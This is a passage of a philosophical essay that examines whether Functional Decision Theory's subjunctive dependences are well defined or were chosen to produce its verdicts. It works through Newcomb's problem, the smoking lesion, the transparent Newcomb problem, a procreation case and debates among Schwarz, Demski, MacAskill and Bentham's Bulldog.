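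*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* addresses the missing procedure more directly. It was part of a debate that began when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that FDT's logical counterfactuals can never be well defined. Another reply, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, defends FDT's answers but doesn't address that objection. *Pragmatic FDT* proposes dropping logical counterfactuals and checking only whether someone can construct a suitable match between the agent's decision process and another process.

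Let *f* be the agent's map from inputs to outputs. Another process *g* matches it if some reversible relabelling *φ* of inputs and outputs gives

$$g = \varphi \circ f \circ \varphi^{-1}$$

For MacAskill's two calculators, *φ* leaves the keys alone and reverses the sign on the display. The match can cover only the inputs and outputs that matter for the decision. A pragmatic FDT agent then takes four steps:

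1. She works out what CDT recommends and its expected utility, as a default.
2. She searches for likely matches between her decision process and parts of the world.
3. For each match, she finds the best map *f*, assuming that choosing *f* also sets the matching process. She weights this by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as CDT expects.
4. If the best result beats the default, she adopts it. If not, she follows CDT.

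According to the post, an agent finds a match when the predictor simulates her, so she one-boxes. If the predictor instead checks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing, she finds no match, because nobody has seen the gene change with people's decisions, and she takes both boxes. She finds no match in the smoking lesion case either, so she smokes. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts that verdicts can switch abruptly as a predictor becomes more sophisticated, because the switch occurs where a useful match appears. They can also switch back, since an agent clever enough to detect that she is in a simulation would one-box there and two-box in reality.

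The four steps leave a gap even in Newcomb's problem. Let *q* be the probability that the match is real, and *b* the probability that box B is full according to the agent's causal model. The default, two-boxing, is worth 1,000,000*b* + 1,000 dollars. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000,000(1 − *q*)*b*, so it beats the default only if

$$q(1 - b) > 0.001$$

The post doesn't say what *b* should be. Suppose the agent is certain of the match, but also 99.95% sure that the box is full because she expects a nearly perfect predictor to have foreseen that she would one-box. One-boxing is then worth $500 less than the default, so she takes both boxes. Evaluating two-boxing under the match as well fixes this, because one-boxing is then better whenever *q* is above 0.1%, whatever *b* is. The post's brief remark on extortion has a similar gap. It says that an agent facing extortion ignores the match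 and falls back on CDT, but CDT agents pay the mechanical blackmailer.

*Pragmatic FDT* leaves the search for matches to "the ordinary tools we humans use". Exact copies and faithful simulations are the easy cases. Two different sorting programs may match because they always return the same list, and two negotiators from the same culture may match only in how they respond to a low offer. When nobody can see inside a process, one can test it on many inputs, looking for one where its output differs from that of the agent's process. A claimed predictor should face randomized trials to check that she isn't relying on something like the gene. This advice is more specific than what Yudkowsky and Soares give, but it isn't an algorithm, and *Pragmatic FDT* accepts that agents with different abilities will find different matches and so decide differently.

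Finding a match also doesn't establish a dependence. The post gives the example of two thermostats from rival firms that both switch on the heating below a set temperature, so they match over the inputs that matter. But if the owner of one reprograms it to stay off in the cold, the other will still switch on. Step 3 assumes that choosing *f* also sets the matching process, which is a dependence judgement. Randomized trials can support that judgement for predictors, because an experimenter can vary people's programs and see whether the predictions follow. They can't support it for isolated twins, because reprogramming one twin doesn't change the other. *Pragmatic FDT* nevertheless counts the exact copy among its easiest cases and recommends cooperating.

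## Were the dependences chosen to give the wanted verdicts?

Nobody has a procedure for working out the dependences, so a sceptic may suspect that FDT's defenders chose the verdicts first and then drew the arrows to produce them. Different critics have made different parts of this charge, and some of the best evidence for it is the order in which Yudkowsky and Soares present their theory.

Before defining subjunctive dependence or drawing any graph, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who will face Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion. They say that the sort of agent they expect to do best will take one box and smoke. A few pages later, they introduce subjunctive dependence with the same contrast. They say that predictor-like things depend in some respect on what the agent will do, while lesion-like things don't, and they call this kind of dependence subjunctive. Later still, they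 draw an arrow to the prediction and none to the cancer, and find that equation (4) prescribes one-boxing and smoking.

Equation (4) would have fitted any other pair of verdicts just as well:

| Arrow to the prediction? | Arrow to the cancer? | Verdicts from equation (4) | Theory that usually gives this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | One-box, smoke | FDT |
| Yes | Yes | One-box, refrain | EDT |
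| No | No | Two-box, smoke | CDT |
| No | Yes | Two-box, refrain | None of the three |

The fact that the equation can give the first pair of verdicts is no evidence for it. Any evidence has to come from the reasons for drawing one arrow and omitting the other. If the main reason is that those verdicts look right, the argument is circular.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill points out that a defender of FDT who wanted to one-box even against the predictor who goes by nationality could just say that the prediction subjunctively depends on the agent's decision. He objects that without an account of subjunctive dependence "we just have no way of assessing" such a claim, which is why he calls the theory a promissory note. Schwarz adds that FDT agents do better only on an interpretation of success "tailored to FDT".

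Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a critic with a similar worry, who says that FDT agents are deluded about what they control and that their success in the paper's "hand-picked dilemmas" may not extend to others. They reply that a CDT agent in a deterministic world also imagines doing things that she won't do, so she is no less deluded. This answers the complaint about control but doesn't address the choice of dilemmas or arrows.

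### Filling the gap with probabilities

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, argues that FDT hardly ever gives a recommendation. A predictor's algorithm is normally similar to the agent's but not identical. Applying FDT then requires knowing what the predictor's algorithm would return in an impossible world where the agent's algorithm returned something else. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact about this, so FDT "falls silent" unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

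The essay then tries to fill the gap with ordinary probabilities. The agent could compare how much she would expect to get if she learned that her algorithm one-boxes with how much she would expect if she learned that it two-boxes. But this turns FDT into updateless EDT. Suppose a gene makes people likely to two-box, and the predictor looks only for the gene. The agent would expect to lack the gene and find the million if she learned that her algorithm one-boxes, so she would take one box. For the same reason, she would not smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

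A narrower repair would count only what the agent learns about other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion because it isn't an algorithm. The essay's counterexample is an algorithm that checks whether people have the lesion and, if they do, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. If this algorithm is as reliable as the original lesion, the agent again refrains from smoking.

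Bentham's Bulldog rejects the first repair by objecting, "But FDT isn't supposed to say that!" So even a hostile critic treats the verdicts as fixed and tests definitions of dependence against them. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that ignores both irrelevant traits, such as whether two people make similar jokes, and the correlation between their decisions, but doubts that any suitable measure is left once both are excluded.

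"Falls silent" is too strong, and a footnote in the essay exempts algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated. Two programs with different code may provably return the same answer, which is a non-statistical reason to link them. The objection is much stronger when the predictor is human, because nobody can prove that her reasoning will match the agent's.

Bentham's Bulldog also finds a paradox in a prisoner's dilemma between psychological duplicates. If the other player defects, the agent should defect too. But then they are running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate. If she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should defect. This loop arises only if she holds the other player's act fixed while varying her own, which an FDT agent who has drawn the arrow to her duplicate doesn't do. She can escape the loop, but only by using an arrow that the essay says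 she isn't entitled to draw.

A reader commenting on the essay said that critics of FDT should acknowledge that it contains interesting ideas, even if they can't accept it as it stands. The reader also thought that Chalmers's account of implementation could answer the worry about MacAskill's two calculators, since on that account they would run the same algorithm with different labels. That would help identify copies, but the essay's main question was about algorithms that differ.

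### Which problems count as fair

If the claim that FDT agents do better than others could be stated without relying on the arrows, it would be an independent reason to accept them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory can win everywhere, since a mind reader might give a million dollars only to people who follow EDT, or only to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. They therefore claim superiority only in fair problems, where the agent has accurate beliefs and only what she does "in the dilemma at hand" affects the outcome.

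Bentham's Bulldog uses a similar example, in which a predictor fills a box for those who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and says that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way. The comparison isn't quite right, because an agent's winnings in the example depend on what she would do in a different problem, which the words "in the dilemma at hand" exclude.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a harder case, a game that punishes anyone who does the same thing as a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows FDT. Suppose there are two buttons, and the copy presses the left one. Anyone who presses the right one escapes punishment, whatever theory she follows, so punishment seems to depend only on behaviour. A CDT agent can press the right button, but Fiona always does what her copy does, so she always loses. They call this intuitively unfair to Fiona, and suggest comparing her result with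 a CDT agent's result in a game that punishes doing the same thing as a copy of that CDT agent. They admit that they have no principled, general way to convert one game into the other.

They also say that they haven't managed to construct an "intuitively fair" problem where FDT loses to a rival. Yet FDT does lose in this problem, and they rule the problem out by intuition. Their intuition may be sound, but a critic can't test a claim of superiority if its defenders decide case by case which losses count.

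Schwarz asks what kind of dependence the definition of a fair problem uses. If it is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. CDT's defenders accept that subjunctive dependence is the relevant kind, but as they understand it, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the winnings also depend on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. To count the problem as fair, one has to say that the contents depend on her behaviour, which is the dependence in dispute.

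The definition of fairness also raises a problem for FDT's own list of successes. On a strict reading, the problem in which the predictor goes by nationality is unfair because the outcome depends on where the agent comes from, but the smoking lesion is then unfair too, because the outcome depends on whether she has the lesion. A looser reading would require only that nothing rewards or punishes an agent for how she reaches her decision. Both problems then count as fair, and FDT does better than a theory that one-boxes in the first or refrains from smoking in the second, if the groups being compared have the same mix of nationalities or lesions. Defenders can choose either reading, but they can't use the strict one to excuse FDT in the first problem and the loose one to claim a success in the second.

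Demski agreed in his comments on MacAskill's article that the FDT paper "dropped the ball" on fairness. He suggested stating the claim for single-player games that can be written as a tree of moves. In that setting nobody can describe an unfair problem, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility by the prior. This makes the claim precise, but whoever writes Newcomb's problem as a tree has to decide whether the prediction is another occurrence of the agent's own move or a move by chance. The agent should one-box in the first case and two-box in the second.

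He had a better answer to the complaint that every theory wins by its own standard. He said that if CDT and EDT agents could choose a procedure for later problems, they would prefer FDT to their own theories in many of the paper's examples, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. This gives a CDT agent a reason to want the arrow to a future predictor. That reason doesn't extend to a twin on the other side of the universe, because nothing she chooses now can affect that twin.

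### Testing a theory against cases

FDT's defenders can also accept part of the charge but deny that it damages the theory. Philosophers often test a principle against firm judgements about cases, and when the two conflict, they give up whichever seems less secure. Demski does something similar when he treats awkward cases as requirements that an account of logical counterfactuals must meet.

The method works best if most people share the judgements. Schwarz writes that he knows of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict, and suspects that Ahmed thinks the same of EDT. Bentham's Bulldog believes that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT, though many newcomers to the subject like something similar. So there is no agreement that every theory must recommend both one-boxing and smoking.

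Yudkowsky and Soares don't simply follow popular judgement either. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. CDT and EDT agents know that they won't pay once they are safe, so they can't promise honestly, and the driver leaves them in the desert. Many people think that the agent should pay.

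In the transparent Newcomb problem, both boxes are see-through, and the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave box A on seeing both full. Yudkowsky and Soares say that most people would take both boxes here, although the structure is the same as the hitchhiker's. An FDT agent takes one. She reasons that if her response to two full boxes is to take one, she will probably see a full box B, and if she is wrongly shown an empty one she can take the $1,000:

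$$\text{one-box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 990{,}010$$

$$\text{two-box: } 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

They conclude that intuitions that depend so much on how a story is told deserve little trust, and that the utility a theory achieves matters more. This shows that they are willing to follow the theory where it is unpopular, but it also weakens the appeal to ordinary method. If intuition is unreliable about what to do in front of a full box, they need a reason to rely on it when deciding which arrows to draw.

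Under the ordinary method, a principle also normally has to cover the next case without revision. FDT's equation stays the same, but each case gets a new graph, so someone can always respond to a surprising verdict by revising the graph. The theory can be tested only if its defenders use the same standard for drawing arrows every time.

### Procreation

Schwarz tests this with a case in which an agent is deciding whether to have children, which she knows would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not procreating, there is a significant chance that she wouldn't exist, and she would much rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends procreating. A CDT agent takes her own existence as settled, stays childless and has a much better life.

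To see how much depends on the arrow, suppose that not existing is worth 0 to her, a miserable life with children is worth 80, and a happy childless life is worth 100. Let *w* be the probability that her father's decision would have differed if her function's output had. Then

$$\text{procreate: } 80 \qquad\qquad \text{don't procreate: } 100(1-w)$$

and she should procreate if *w* is above 20%.

No one would have designed a theory to give this verdict. The first reader to comment on Schwarz's post, in January 2019, defended FDT with an infinite regress. If the agent's father procreated for the same reason as she does, so did his father, and so on. The first person in the line had no such reason and would have stayed childless, so the others could not exist. The reader added that if fathers and children only probably decide alike, FDT still makes the agent's existence more likely. Schwarz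 replied that he had meant the uncertain version, and that he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it.

The regress is less damaging than the reader thought, because a decision function takes the agent's beliefs as input. The first person in the line only has to believe, wrongly, that his father followed FDT. Whether FDT agents do better depends on whom one counts. Among people who exist, the childless CDT agent is better off, though in this story she exists only because her father followed FDT. If one also counts the people who would never have been born, families that follow FDT do better.

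FDT's defenders could avoid the verdict by leaving out the arrow to the father, since his memories differ from his daughter's and equation (4) therefore gives him a separate node. But the ten voters also have different memories, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat their decisions as linked because they reason alike. The father's decision is linked to his daughter's by the same standard. If defenders accept the verdict, as the first commenter did, they show that the arrows aren't always chosen for convenience. If they drop the arrow here but keep it for the voters, they need a reason other than misery for treating the two cases differently.

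### How agents come to face the problem

Demski had another defence of adding structure that a story leaves out. He thought that a decision problem should always come with a definite way of putting agents into it, which he called its "construction". One then judges agents by how well they do when put into the problem this way. On this view, a bare description of someone holding a letter or facing two boxes is incomplete, so completing it isn't cheating.

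He used the rule to defend FDT's verdict in Bomb, since people who would take the left box almost never face a bomb under the construction. He added that some constructions fail when one tries to put agents with certain theories into them, and he counted this in those theories' favour.

The rule sometimes lets us compare winnings instead of arguing about which arrows belong in the graph. In the smoking lesion case, the share of people with lesions is fixed before we specify how they decide. A group of FDT agents then does slightly better than a group that never smokes. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor examines each agent after she arrives, and the one-boxers end up with more money than the two-boxers.

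But a construction must also specify how many decisions change when one agent replaces another. For twins who have never had any contact, we could replace the decision procedure in both twins or in just one. Neither comparison is obviously correct, and choosing between them means deciding whether to draw the arrow.

CDT's defenders can also reject the rule. Demski acknowledged that if Bomb included only the certain facts about the two boxes, it would still be the same problem for CDT and EDT, but a radically different one for FDT. Schwarz proposed the opposite test, comparing the theories' results across a wide range of problems "no matter how these problems came about". He thought selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, but conceded he couldn't prove that his test was the more adequate one.

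### What CDT and EDT also take as given

The remaining defence is that every decision theory needs inputs that it doesn't explain. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a general formula for expected utility that all three theories share, which in simpler notation is

$$\mathrm{EU}(a) = \sum_{o} U(o)\, P_x(a \hookrightarrow o)$$

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. *U*(*o*) is an outcome's utility, and *P*ₓ(*a* ↪ *o*) is its probability in the hypothetical where the agent does *a* after observing *x*. The hooked arrow's meaning differs between the theories. In EDT it means conditioning on the act, in CDT intervening on the act, and in FDT intervening on the function's output. The philosopher James Joyce wrote that decision theories disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". Yudkowsky and Soares quote him, describe this perspective as a free parameter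 in his theorem, and present FDT as another way of setting it.

Joyce's point justifies setting the parameter differently for different theories, but not for different problems within one theory. FDT's defenders would be doing the latter if they drew arrows to get the verdicts they wanted. In CDT, the causal facts determine the hypotheticals. In FDT, the facts about subjunctive dependence should determine them, but the objection is that nobody can say what those facts are.

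EDT's verdicts depend on a probability distribution that someone has to supply, because its equation doesn't specify one. Yudkowsky and Soares put a question mark for the EDT agent's probability of one-boxing in their model of Newcomb's problem. They say that if she were certain to one-box, she couldn't consider two-boxing, so a suitable prior could make her do anything. Schwarz objects that an undefined value for the other act doesn't make the expected act better, and that many authors have argued that one can condition on events of probability zero.

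Demski said that CDT is at "the same level of promissory-note-ness" as FDT, since it takes the causal structure of a problem as given, just as FDT takes the logical structure. He doubted that a method for learning causal structure would be much easier to provide than one for learning logical structure, though he allowed that it might seem so. He imagined a robot playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The robot might easily infer that it controls the simulation, and find it harder to work out that the two run on separate computers. He said that ordinary methods of causal inference would tend to produce the arrows that FDT requires here, though he admitted this would be by accident.

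He also thought that CDT would eventually need an account of mathematical counterfactuals, because "physics is math". Another commenter found this too reductive, because one can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask the ordinary causal question of what would happen if something suddenly changed its state. Schwarz and Bentham's Bulldog similarly deny that CDT requires an agent to imagine anything impossible. They say that a CDT agent who will take two boxes can imagine taking one and her decision function returning one-boxing, while the contents of the box stay the same.

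The comparison is fair for the thought experiments, since no one can run trials on an imaginary lesion and CDT's graphs also come from the story. But people dispute FDT's graph more than CDT's. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a causal graph of Newcomb's problem with no arrow from the act to the prediction, and CDT's defenders accept it. The dispute over FDT's graph began with the standard example.

The theories also differ in what could correct a mistake. Pearl's methods can often recover a causal graph from observation and experiment, but FDT can borrow them only for arrows that follow a causal route:

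| Theory | Input it needs | What could correct the input |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Probabilities | Observed frequencies |
| CDT | Probabilities and a causal graph | Observation, and experiments on acts |
| FDT | Probabilities and a dependence graph | Experiments on programs for some arrows, no known method for the rest |

A CDT theorist who wanted one-boxing couldn't get it by adding an arrow from the act to the prediction, because an experiment could show that the arrow is wrong. An experimenter could assign acts at random after the predictor has left and find that the contents of the box don't vary with them. No such experiment could test an FDT theorist's link between two isolated twins, and if dependences are a matter of opinion, the link can't be mistaken at all. The comparison with CDT therefore shows that a decision theory is allowed to rely on a graph supplied from outside, but it doesn't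 answer the suspicion that FDT's defenders chose the untestable arrows to get the verdicts they wanted.

### Commitments instead of dependences

A July 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, offers a way to keep FDT's recommendations without defending the dependences it assumes. It explains the recommendations by something like "cooperating with your past self", which it treats as a consideration outside decision theory, and argues that this makes them much less counterintuitive. For example, the hitchhiker would pay because, while in the desert, she had good reason to commit to paying. The same writer's overview, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, says that in practice all the recommendations of this family of theories fit the new framework, which it calls mundane and uncontroversial. It adds that the full theory makes sense only with certain metaphysical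 commitments, which the writer then defends.

MacAskill had proposed something similar in 2019. He recommended using CDT to assess kinds of people as well as acts. One could then say that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act, but the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, at least if other people can tell this about them. The main difference is that MacAskill still considers the cooperative act irrational.

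If commitments explain the verdicts, the charge that the arrows were chosen to suit those verdicts is much weaker, because what a commitment would have achieved is mostly a causal question. But isolated twins remain a problem, as they were for Yudkowsky's test of binding oneself beforehand. The framework can recommend that they cooperate only if it reintroduces some other kind of dependence.

A commenter on the July post objected to the change of subject because they thought it gave up the argument over what "rational" means to make the recommendations easier to accept. They thought winning that argument mattered more, partly because they had little idea what the theory concretely recommends.
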